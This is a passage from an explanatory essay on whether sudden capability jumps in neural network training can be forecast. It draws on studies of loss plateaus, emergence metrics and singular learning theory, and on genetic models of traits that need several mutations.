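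In a different task, attention improved visibly before the jump. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head to add each neighbouring pair in a list of 16 numbers, keeping the remainder after division by 17. The first output was a copy of the first number, which the network learned early before stalling on the sums.

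They measured the share of attention that went to the numbers needed for each answer. Between steps 50 and 150, this share rose noticeably while the loss hardly fell. The network learned sooner when they multiplied the attention on those numbers by 10 from the start of training, and later when they reduced it to a half or a fifth. The measure therefore tracked something that affected how long the plateau lasted.

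Gopalani and Hu also copied some of the weights from a trained network into an untrained one. When they supplied both the attention weights and the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens), the rest of the network learned without a significant plateau. Supplying the embeddings without the attention weights did not remove the plateau, and neither did supplying the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Unlike the parts in the toy model, these parts are therefore not interchangeable, and attention was the bottleneck.

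The previous-token pattern need not be the bottleneck in other tasks. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, a perfect pattern made almost no difference. A forecaster would have to find out which part is slow to form before deciding what to measure.

The number of parts may explain why Reddy's attention patterns gave less warning than Gopalani and Hu's. An induction circuit needs two attention layers to work together, while adding neighbouring numbers needs only one. Suppose that in the toy model a researcher can detect a part once it reaches 0.1:

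| Number of parts | Time from detection until the product reaches 0.5 | Share of the whole wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 50% |
| 3 | 9 | 9% |
| 4 | 50 | 1% |

When a capability has more parts, the warning lasts longer but covers a smaller share of the plateau. A researcher who tests only widely spaced checkpoints could easily miss it.

### Plateaus with and without measurable progress

The clearest case of progress under a flat loss is in *Awakening of the Buddha* (Kumar, 2026). Kumar trained two-layer networks on functions that depend on only a few directions in a large input space. For one function of two directions, Kumar scored how well the directions the network was most sensitive to covered the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The score rose from 0.028 to 0.986 in the first 200 of 20,000 updates, while the loss stayed near its starting value.

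Kumar then froze the network's internal features at different points in training and fitted a new output layer to them. The refitted network's error fell from 0.829 at the start to 0.455 at update 200. The features had become much more useful, but the original network's output was still too weak to reflect this.

Refitting may be more practical for a forecaster because it needs only examples with correct answers. The alignment score requires knowing the correct directions, and Gopalani and Hu's measure requires knowing where the network should attend. Kumar also proved that, for certain functions, the alignment score and the refitting measure both improve substantially during a plateau and the loss later falls. But the theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and exact average gradients, and it gives no practical estimate of how much training a network needs.

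The height of a plateau in the loss can show what a network has already learned, even when its internal progress is hard to see. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained transformers to complete sentences from an artificial grammar. The loss levelled off at values that Parley could calculate from the grammar, each corresponding to using more of the sentence's hidden structure. Measurements of the networks' internal activity showed the matching structure at each stage. A forecaster could use such values to work out which stage comes next, but not when it will begin.

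Splitting a task into steps has the same limitation. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, trained a small transformer on puzzles in which potions turn one stone into another. They wrote its accuracy as the product of three probabilities: choosing one of the puzzle's eight stones, choosing from the correct half of those eight, and choosing the right stone within that half. The network first learned to restrict its answers to the eight stones. It then learned to pick the right stone within a half, while its choice of half stayed at or below chance. The breakdown correctly identified choosing the half as the missing skill. But the score for that skill dipped before it rose, so extrapolating from the dip would have predicted the wrong direction.

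On other plateaus, the network may be making no progress on the capability. In the two-weight example of competition in section 4, sign-based gradient descent made no progress on the rare task until it had nearly finished learning the common one. Measuring the parts of the rare task would have given no warning, but measuring progress on the common task would have indicated when learning on the rare one was about to start.

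If a plateau ended by random search, there would be no warning, because the chance of success would be the same at every step. Repeating the training with many seeds can test for this, since random search would make some runs succeed very early. Barak and colleagues found no such runs on parity, which was evidence of hidden progress even before they looked inside any network. Section 10 covers how much the timing of a jump varies between seeds.

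## Are sudden jumps phase transitions, or products of measurement?

Some jumps are products of measurement. Several well-known jumps between smaller and larger language models disappear when researchers replace a pass-or-fail score with one that gives partial credit. Other jumps, such as the one in a model's ability to copy during training, are visible in the loss, so a pass-or-fail score can't have created them.

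It is harder to show that these real jumps are phase transitions, meaning abrupt changes from one kind of internal solution to another. Singular learning theory predicts such changes for an idealised learner, and researchers have found stages in small transformers that resemble them. But the theory orders solutions by accuracy and complexity, so it can predict that one skill comes before another even when neither depends on the other.

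### How a steady improvement can look like a jump

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
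| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with $p = 0.6$ will more often than not score exactly zero on 100 questions, and so appear to have no ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this explains many reports of emergence across model sizes. They tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped when the answers had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With larger test sets, even the smallest model did better than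 chance on exact match.

Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in a different way. A model that gives the right one of two options a probability of 0.49 scores 0, and at 0.51 it scores 1. If the probability passes 0.5 on many questions at about the same model size, accuracy jumps. For the same change in probability, the Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps in multiple-choice accuracy on tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored such tasks with the Brier score instead, the jumps disappeared.

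They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities an earlier researcher had listed on BIG-Bench appeared under two scores, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match. This is weaker evidence than the re-scoring, because it depends on how often the benchmark uses those two scores.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some of the reported abrupt gains in ability came from the analysis, but not that language models never gain abilities abruptly. The jump in exact-match accuracy still matters for many purposes, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Their argument is most useful to forecasters, who can often predict the jump by measuring $p$. If $p$ is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in three successively larger models and the trend holds, it will be 0.9 in the fifth model, which will get about 35% of the ten-token answers right.

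### Multiplying scores or multiplying parts

The same arithmetic applies to skills. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The models learned to draw shapes from a code specifying shape, colour and size. The training images showed large red circles and shapes that differed from them in only one of these attributes. The researchers then asked for small blue triangles, which the models had never seen.

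The model managed this suddenly, around the 40th pass through the data. Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. If these are 0.95, 0.1 and 0.95, the product is only 0.09, although the average is 0.67. If the colour probability then rises to 0.9, the product jumps to 0.81. In the experiment, colour was the bottleneck. The model learned to produce strong blues late, probably because most training images were red. Multiplying the probabilities therefore obscured the model's early progress on shape and size, but the model also made real progress on colour late in training.

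Okawa and colleagues also offer a toy model in which each of $n$ abilities has a fixed chance $q$ of appearing at each step. The probability of having all of them by step $t$ is

$$P = \left(1-(1-q)^t\right)^n$$

With $q = 0.01$, a single ability has a 50% chance of being present by step 69, and all ten have a 50% chance by step 269. The probability of having all ten rises later but no faster. It takes about 300 steps to go from 10% to 90%, compared with about 220 for a single ability. Its curve looks steeper only relative to the long wait before the rise, or on a logarithmic time axis.

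The toy model in section 5 also multiplies parts, but there weak parts slow each other's growth. In Okawa's version, each part develops at its own speed, and the product only gives the probability of having them all. A researcher can tell the two apart by scoring each part separately. If the parts improve steadily while the combined score stays flat, the flatness comes from multiplying them in the score. If the parts are stuck too, they may be slowing each other's learning.

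### Jumps that survive a continuous score

| Jump | Where it appears | What a continuous score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit addition in GPT-3 | Between model sizes | Smooth improvement |
| Multiple-choice tasks in LaMDA | Between model sizes | The jump disappears |
| Exam questions (MMLU and C-Eval) | Below a certain training loss | The jump remains |
| Copying repeated phrases | During training | A bump in the loss |
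| Grammatical attention in BERT | During training | A steep drop in the loss |
| Hidden parities | During training | A plateau in the loss, then a drop |

The exam questions come from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. Accuracy rose above chance once the loss fell below a threshold. The Brier score and the probability of the correct choice began to rise or fall at the same point. The questions require the model to choose among labelled options, so part of the jump may come from learning that format. The threshold also isn't universal. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes evidence that models with equal loss can have very different abilities when their training data differ.

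The survey mentions another kind of jump that a continuous score doesn't remove. Models that differ only in random seed can split into two groups, one that has gained the ability and one that hasn't. Averaging the groups can make the ability seem to improve gradually with size, though no single model improved gradually. Section 10 discusses these differences further.

The best-supported jumps occur during training, when a network changes abruptly as measured by the loss it is trained to reduce. The objection that jumps are a product of how performance is scored is strongest for comparisons between models of different sizes, which first made emergence famous.

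### Breakthroughs inside a smooth loss

A continuous score can also conceal jumps if it averages over too much, because many abrupt improvements on separate tasks can add up to a smooth curve (Section 4). In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such improvements without choosing in advance which skills to test.

Their method, POLCA, splits the loss twice. It first follows the loss on each token separately, because different tokens need different skills. It then divides each change in that loss among directions in weight space, because one token may need several skills. For a direction $b$, the main part of the change is

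$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \, \langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

which is the slope of the token's loss along $b$, multiplied by how far training moved the weights along $b$. A second term corrects for curvature. The researchers chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply, then grouped tokens whose losses changed at similar times.

They tried this on a transformer with 9 million weights, trained to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best group from POLCA. POLCA groups tokens separately for each direction, which gives it more chances to produce a good group, but luck is an unlikely explanation because one of its two leading directions already gave a group with 90% carries.

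The average loss on this task flattened after step 1,000. Kangaslahti and colleagues found that 36% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after that point, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. They define a breakthrough as the moment when a curve accelerates most. Even a gentle curve has such a moment, so the 36% includes any group that accelerated most after step 1,000, whether or not it improved abruptly.

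A transformer with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia gave similar results. For some groups of tokens, the loss along a single direction changed suddenly while the group's total loss stayed smooth. One group contained tokens where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

Kangaslahti and colleagues show that total loss can change smoothly even when loss along individual directions changes abruptly. But loss can fall along one direction while rising along another, in which case the model's answers improve little or not at all. These hidden changes are good candidates for precursors, but a forecaster would still have to show that a capability follows them. The method is hard to scale up because it needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations.

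### Why a Bayesian learner switches abruptly

If some jumps are real, we need to explain what changes during them. Developmental interpretability, a research programme that studies how structure forms inside networks as they train, bases its explanation on singular learning theory. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings compute the same function.

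The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive, rather than adjusting a single set of weights. It favours solutions that fit the data well and have many nearby settings that fit almost equally well.

The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures that room. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's. As $\epsilon$ becomes small,

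$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a slowly changing factor. If the loss around a solution is $u^2$ in a single weight $u$, cutting $\epsilon$ by a factor of 100 leaves a tenth of the room, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $u^4$, about a third of the room remains, and $\lambda = 1/4$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. So $\lambda$ is a kind of effective complexity, and for an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with $d$ weights it equals $d/2$.

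After $n$ examples, only settings with a loss within roughly $1/n$ of the best are still plausible, and their volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$. The probability of a region is therefore about $e^{-nL} \times n^{-\lambda}$, where $L$ is the loss of its best solution. Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

The learner concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy. The penalty for errors grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the penalty for complexity grows much more slowly, so a complex and accurate solution eventually has lower free energy than a simple and less accurate one.

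Suppose that a simple solution has $L = 0.50$ and $\lambda = 10$, and a complex one has $L = 0.49$ and $\lambda = 30$. They tie when

$$0.01\,n = 20 \log n$$

which happens at about $n = 19{,}800$.

| Examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,176 | Overwhelmingly for the simple one |
| 19,000 | 9,598.5 | 9,605.6 | About 1,100 to 1 for the simple one |
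| 19,800 | 9,998.9 | 9,998.8 | About even |
| 20,500 | 10,349.3 | 10,342.8 | About 620 to 1 for the complex one |
| 30,000 | 15,103 | 15,009 | Overwhelmingly for the complex one |

Increasing the data by 8%, from 19,000 to 20,500 examples, almost completely reverses the learner's preference between solutions. The solutions have nearly the same loss, so a large internal change can accompany a small improvement.

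The formula is less useful for predicting when a real network will switch, because it requires the loss and complexity of a solution the network hasn't yet found. If the difference in $\lambda$ were 30 instead of 20, the switch would come at about 31,000 examples. The formula also leaves out smaller terms, including a constant that depends on the learner's starting probabilities. A constant of 10 would move the switch by about 1,100 examples.

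### Estimating complexity during training

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large transformer, so researchers estimate it by disturbing the weights. Starting from a checkpoint $w^*$, a program repeatedly follows the gradient, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. The estimate is the average rise in loss, scaled up:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

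Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples and $\beta$ sets the strength of the loss relative to the noise. If the weights can move in many directions from the solution without raising the loss, the estimate is low.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed this estimate through the training of a two-layer language model with 3 million weights. They divided training wherever the curve briefly levelled off, which gave five stages. Only then did they check what the model was learning in each:

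1. It learned which tokens commonly follow which.
2. It learned longer common sequences and began to use information about position.
3. Previous-token heads formed.
4. Induction heads formed, and the model became much better at using its context.
5. It changed little as training converged.

The complexity curve uses no information about attention heads, so its agreement with the formation of the copying circuit is a success for the method. A smaller transformer that fitted linear functions also learned in stages. It first learned the best answer it could give without using the examples in the prompt, then learned to use those examples, and finally specialised in the kinds of function common in training. Runs with other seeds went through similar stages.

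Not every stage matched a clear change in the network, and even when they coincided, the timing doesn't show that complexity drove the change. Researchers also can't tell that a stage has ended until the curve leaves a plateau. Previous-token heads came before induction heads in these stages, as section 2 describes, but this order adds no new evidence that induction heads require them.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated the coefficient for one attention head at a time by disturbing only that head's weights. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training and later diverged. Grouping the curves by shape separated the heads by function, with induction heads in one group and heads that memorise common token sequences in others.

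The researchers also varied the text on which they measured the loss. Two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. When they ablated that head, the predictions that worsened most involved more punctuation and special characters.

The induction heads ended with lower coefficients than the heads that memorised many sequences, even though the network had learned common sequences first. This shows that "simple things first" is too crude a reading of the theory. A memorising head stores many patterns, each of which may add little complexity, and the free energy depends on how much a change lowers the loss as well as how much complexity it adds. Induction heads may also have formed late for reasons unrelated to complexity. They need two layers to develop together, as in the case that produced a plateau in section 5.

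Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory defines $\lambda$ at a minimum of the loss, and that a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. They trust the ranking of the estimates of $\lambda$ more than their values.

### When the same data helps or hurts

If a network learns in stages, the same training example might be useful in one stage and harmful in another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) derives this prediction from singular learning theory. At a transition, a Bayesian learner splits its probability between two solutions. Examples on which the solutions disagree then strongly affect each other, most strongly when the split is even.

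They first tested this on a small network that learned the features of eight living things. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, a dog example helped it learn about sparrows. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example made it worse at sparrows. Removing data during the short period when its estimated influence peaked changed the loss more than removing it at other times.

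The experiment by Lee and colleagues most relevant to prerequisites concerns copying. In a transformer with 3 million weights, induction heads normally formed at around step 7,000. The researchers quadrupled the loss on copyable tokens for 500 steps, and varied only the starting step across runs.

| Start of the extra weighting | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | They formed late or never became stable |
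| Step 2,000 | Little effect on when they formed |
| Step 4,000 or 5,000 | They formed sooner, as early as about step 5,000 |

The extra practice helped only after something else in the network had changed. We would expect this if copying has a prerequisite, and previous-token heads are an obvious candidate. But the experiment doesn't show what had changed, and the early practice may have done harm by encouraging the network to predict those tokens in a different way. All the runs had the same starting weights and data order, so they are easy to compare, but they don't show how much the period when extra practice helps varies between seeds.

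Influence did not give an earlier warning than existing measures. When Lee and colleagues trained another small model and saved it every 100 steps, the usual score for induction heads began to rise just before the influence between repeated tokens did.

### A test with a billion weights

In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun published the most demanding check of these measurements, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how the billion-weight Pythia model closes nested brackets, such as those in "( [ ] )". They used ablations and related experiments to identify a circuit of 26 attention heads and feed-forward layers. Then they asked whether the shape of the loss around each component changed when the component's importance changed.

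For all 144 components at all 154 public checkpoints, they measured how steeply the loss rises, on average, when a component's weights move. Changes in this steepness from one checkpoint to the next had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing the component. At first sight, this suggests that researchers could watch circuits form without working out what each component does.

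But most of the agreement came from a trend across the entire model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's ablation effect with the median effect across all components, the correlation was still 0.50. A second measure, which counts how many directions the loss constrains and is closer to the local learning coefficient, was more specific to each component. For components outside the circuit, changes in this measure correlated at 0.47 with changes in the ablation effect. For components inside the circuit, the correlation was only 0.09, because these components became more important mainly by strengthening directions that the loss already constrained.

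They also found a problem with the standard way of estimating $\lambda$. At this scale, the noise typically moved each weight by several times its own size, far enough to change the model's predictions, so the estimates describe a wide area around the checkpoint rather than the solution the network has reached. Even so, these estimates tracked the growth of one piece of information the circuit needs, the distance to the last unclosed bracket, better than the more careful local measures did.

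Ji and colleagues studied one model on one artificial task, which it learned gradually and incompletely, predicting the closing bracket correctly about 60% of the time by the end. They therefore could not test whether the geometry changes at a sudden jump. But their results suggest that a change in a large model's geometry may be a poor guide to which capability is forming. On brackets in natural text, the agreement between geometry and ablation at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

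### Does the theory imply that skills depend on one another?

The free energy formula can produce a fixed order of learning among skills that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that skill X lowers the loss by 0.02 and adds 10 to $\lambda$, while skill Y lowers the loss by 0.01 and adds 20. If they use separate weights, their effects on both quantities simply add. The learner gains each skill when

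$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\text{increase in } \lambda}{\text{decrease in loss}}$$

This means the learner needs about 4,200 examples to gain X and 19,800 to gain Y. It always gains X first, but it would gain Y after 19,800 examples even if X didn't exist.

The theory can also represent skills that share parts. Suppose Y needs everything X supplies, so Y adds 20 to $\lambda$ if X is in place and 30 if it isn't. With X in the data, the learner still gains X at 4,200 examples and Y at 19,800. If we remove X from the data, the learner gains Y at about 31,000. The original order is the same whether or not the skills share parts, and only removing X reveals the dependence. Stages in a complexity curve therefore can't replace the experiments in section 4.

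Even in the second case, Y is only delayed. A Bayesian learner's probabilities depend on the data it has seen, not on its intermediate probabilities, so it can move to a distant solution without passing through those in between, whereas a network trained by gradient descent has to get there in small steps. If the only practical route to Y runs through X, the free energy does not reflect that. The formation claim from section 1 is about the route, so the theory is a poor guide to the kind of dependence that would matter most for forecasting.

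### The gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The difference between the two learners can be very large. If the task is to learn the parity of four bits hidden among 100, a Bayesian learner could start with all of the roughly 3.9 million possible sets of four bits as hypotheses. Each random example rules out about half of the sets that remain, so usually only the right one would be left after 30 examples. The estimate for gradient descent in section 5 was on the order of a million steps.

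The toy model in section 5 follows the exact slope of the true loss, as if it had been trained on infinitely many examples. With that much data, a Bayesian learner would already put most of its probability on the most accurate solution, but the toy model still plateaus near zero. The length of the plateau depends on the starting size of the model's parts, which doesn't appear in the two main terms of the free energy. So at least some abrupt jumps in training are not the transitions that singular learning theory describes.

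Proponents acknowledge the gap. Hoogland and colleagues call the Bayesian process an analogy that guided their choice of stages, and Lee and colleagues describe the missing link to gradient descent as the main theoretical gap in their work. They reply that they use the theory to make predictions, which they then test on networks trained in the ordinary way. They also point to a 2023 study by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues of small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. In that study, both Bayesian learning and gradient descent moved rapidly between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated coefficient changed suddenly at the same time.

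This is a reasonable approach, and the stages found in transformers show that the measurements are informative. But most of the successful predictions don't distinguish the Bayesian explanation from its rivals. Lee and colleagues derived the same changes of influence in their small network directly from the equations of gradient descent, without a Bayesian learner. A network that moves from one saddle to the next should also show stages.

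Changing the size of the starting weights would be a more decisive test. If a jump comes from parts that slow each other's growth, starting with weights several times larger should make it happen much earlier. If the jump comes when the data begin to favour a more complex solution, its timing should depend much more on the amount of data than on the size of the starting weights.

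## How do geneticists model traits that need several mutations?

Geneticists use several kinds of model for traits that need more than one mutation. Some predict the order in which the mutations can accumulate, some predict how long a population will take to acquire all of them, and some predict only how fast the population will improve on average. None can predict the generation in which a particular population will gain a trait, and all need measurements that are often hard to get.

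| Model | What it predicts | What researchers must measure first |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness landscape | Which orders are open, and how likely each one is | The fitness of every combination of the mutations |
| Valley crossing | The average wait and how much it varies | Population size, mutation rates, the cost of the first mutation and the benefit of the full set |
| Global epistasis | The average rate of improvement | Current fitness, and how gains shrink as fitness rises |
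| Accumulation model | The likely order of mutations | Which mutations are present in each of many samples |

### Three kinds of interaction

Fitness is reproductive success, though experimenters often measure something related to it, such as resistance to a drug. If $f$ is the fitness of an organism with a given set of mutations, the epistasis between mutations A and B is

$$\varepsilon = f(AB) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\text{neither})$$

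Geneticists measure the interaction between two mutations, A and B, as the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. This difference, called epistasis, is zero if the mutations act independently.

In magnitude epistasis, B changes the size of A's effect but not its direction. Here A adds 3 without B and 8 with it, so $\varepsilon = 5$:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
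| Without A | 10 | 12 |
| With A | 13 | 20 |

In sign epistasis, a mutation helps in one setting and harms in another. Here A costs 2 without B and adds 8 with it, so $\varepsilon = 10$:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 10 | 12 |
| With A | 8 | 20 |

In reciprocal sign epistasis, this is true of both mutations. Each does harm alone, but together they help, and $\varepsilon = 15$:

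| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 10 | 7 |
| With A | 8 | 20 |

The value of $\varepsilon$ doesn't identify the kind of epistasis. Fitnesses of 10, 11, 12 and 28 also give 15, although both mutations always help. The value also depends on the scale. If each of two mutations multiplies drug resistance by ten, resistance goes from 1 to 10 to 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 81, but on a logarithmic scale $\varepsilon$ is zero. Sign epistasis is more robust, because a change of scale that preserves the order of the values can't turn a harmful mutation into a helpful one.

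### How an order closes

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible combination of mutations. Five mutations have $2^5 = 32$ combinations, and a population could acquire them in $5! = 120$ orders. The simplest model of evolution on this landscape assumes that mutations are rare, so each one either spreads through the whole population or disappears before the next arises. It also assumes that only beneficial mutations spread. The population can therefore acquire the mutations in a given order only if each one raises fitness when it is added.

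In the example of sign epistasis, a population can acquire B and then A, because fitness rises from 10 to 12 to 20. It can't acquire A first, because fitness would fall to 8 and selection would remove A. B is therefore a prerequisite of A. In the example of reciprocal sign epistasis, either mutation alone lowers fitness, so the population is stuck at 10.

Weinreich, Watson and Chao (2005), in *Sign Epistasis and Genetic Constraint on Evolutionary Trajectories*, proved that only sign epistasis can stop selection from following a given order of mutations. Without it, every mutation in the fittest combination helps regardless of which others are present, so each step towards that combination raises fitness. They also showed that it can open detours. In the second example, a population that starts with A alone could lose A, gain B and regain A, with its fitness rising from 8 to 10 to 12 to 20.

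They reviewed evidence that such interactions are common in microbes. In one case, two species of bacteria had versions of an RNA gene that differed at four positions. Experimenters built all 14 intermediate versions and found that only five of the 24 possible orders of making the four changes avoided a version with reduced activity.

### Eighteen open orders out of 120

The best-known measured landscape is for a bacterial enzyme that breaks down penicillin and related antibiotics. Five mutations together make the enzyme highly effective against a newer drug, cefotaxime. For *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) built all 32 combinations of these mutations, put them into *E. coli* and measured the drug concentration needed to stop growth. That concentration rose from 0.088 micrograms per millilitre with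 none of the mutations to 4,100 with all five.

Resistance increased at every step in only 18 of the 120 orders. Only two of the five mutations raised resistance when they came first. If every available beneficial mutation had the same chance of spreading next, half of all populations would follow just four of those 18 orders. If mutations with larger benefits were more likely to spread, half would follow just two.

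Chemistry explains some of the closed orders. The mutation G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but less stable. Another, M182T, makes the enzyme more stable but slightly less active. M182T alone did not raise resistance (0.063, compared with 0.088 for the original enzyme), but after G238S it raised resistance from 1.4 to 32, because it offsets the loss of stability caused by G238S.

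This landscape had sign epistasis but only one peak. Every combination other than the full set was a single mutation away from a better one, so a population could take a roundabout route but couldn't get stuck. Strong constraints on the order of mutations therefore don't imply a long wait for the full set.

The count of 18 depends on the rule that every step must raise resistance. *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* (Roy, 2009) found that allowing steps with no effect on resistance opens more paths. The experiment also covered only one drug and five mutations chosen for their large joint effect.

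Measuring a whole landscape soon becomes impractical, because 20 mutations have over a million combinations. Huang, Zhou and Li (2025), in *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, collected 155 complete landscapes with about 2.2 million sequences in total. When they removed half the variants from simulated landscapes, the estimated share of reciprocal sign epistasis hardly changed, from 0.19 to 0.18, but a measure of access to the highest peak fell from 0.67 to 0.32. A partial survey can therefore show which kinds of interaction are common while greatly underestimating the number of open routes.

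### Replaying evolution from the freezer

In the antibiotic study, researchers inferred the orders in which the mutations could evolve but did not observe them evolving. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment made it possible to repeat the evolution of a new trait from earlier points. In 1988, he started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample that they can later revive.

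The medium contains a little glucose and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it.

The ability to use citrate could have come from a rare mutation that was equally likely at any time, or earlier mutations might have made the trait more likely to evolve. Zachary Blount and colleagues (2008) tested this by reviving bacteria from different generations and letting them evolve again. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) reports that these replays used 270 clones and produced 17 new citrate users. The 17 came from 13 of the clones, all from generation 20,000 or later. The original ancestor never produced a citrate user. So the population had changed in a way that made the trait more likely to evolve,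 thousands of generations before the trait appeared.

The 2012 study also identified the mutation that produced the ability. The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. A duplication placed a copy of the gene next to DNA that switches genes on when there is oxygen.

The earlier mutations might have made the duplication more likely, or they might have made it more useful once it had happened, which would be epistasis. To distinguish these possibilities, Blount and colleagues inserted many copies of the rearranged DNA directly into different bacteria. The ancestor could then grow on citrate, but poorly, while a late clone from the lineage that had evolved the trait grew well. This difference supports epistasis, but the ancestor's growth suggests that the earlier mutations were not strictly necessary for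 using citrate, at least when the cell had many copies of the new arrangement.

Blount and colleagues concluded that at least two earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve, one before the bacterial lineages separated and one afterwards. They based this on replays in which 8 of 37 clones from the lineage that later evolved the trait produced citrate users, compared with only 4 of 152 from two related lineages.

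The trait barely helped the bacteria at first. When the researchers gave a late clone a single copy of the new arrangement, the clone took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to begin growing on citrate, although the experiment moves the bacteria every 24 hours. The modified clone still had a 1% advantage over its parent. The citrate users became dominant only after generation 33,000, when extra copies of the arrangement had made them much better at using citrate. Someone tracking only population size would have noticed the change about 2,000 generations late.

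Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, note that after 30 years the trait had still evolved in only one of the twelve populations. A single success shows that the wait can be long but is little evidence of how much it varies, so geneticists need a theory of waiting times to estimate that variation.

### How long it takes to cross a valley

When the first mutation is harmful alone, the population has to cross a fitness valley to reach the better combination. When the first mutation has no effect, the population crosses a plateau instead. In *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) calculated how long these crossings take when the mutations must occur in one particular order.

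Suppose a population has $N$ individuals. The first mutation arises at rate $\mu_0$ per individual per generation and lowers fitness by $\delta$. The second arises among carriers of the first at rate $\mu_1$, and the two together raise fitness by $s$.

In a small population, the first mutation may spread to every individual by chance before the second arises. In a large population this almost never happens. Instead, a small family of carriers survives for a while by luck, and one of its members gains the second mutation. The probability that a new carrier starts a successful family is approximately

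$$p_1 = \frac{-\delta + \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4\mu_1 s}}{2}$$

and the average wait is about $1/(N\mu_0 p_1)$ generations, as long as new carriers arise less than once per generation.

If the first mutation is harmless, $p_1$ is $\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$. A family has a probability of about $1/T$ of lasting $T$ generations, and one that does grows to about $T$ members and has about $T^2$ chances to gain the second mutation. Each chance succeeds with probability $\mu_1 s$, so a family will probably succeed if it lasts about $1/\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$ generations, which happens with probability about $\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$.

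Take $N = 100{,}000$, $\mu_0 = 10^{-6}$, $\mu_1 = 4 \times 10^{-5}$ and $s = 0.1$. Then $\sqrt{\mu_1 s} = 0.002$, and the average wait with a harmless first mutation is

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000 \times 10^{-6} \times 0.002} = 5{,}000 \text{ generations.}$$

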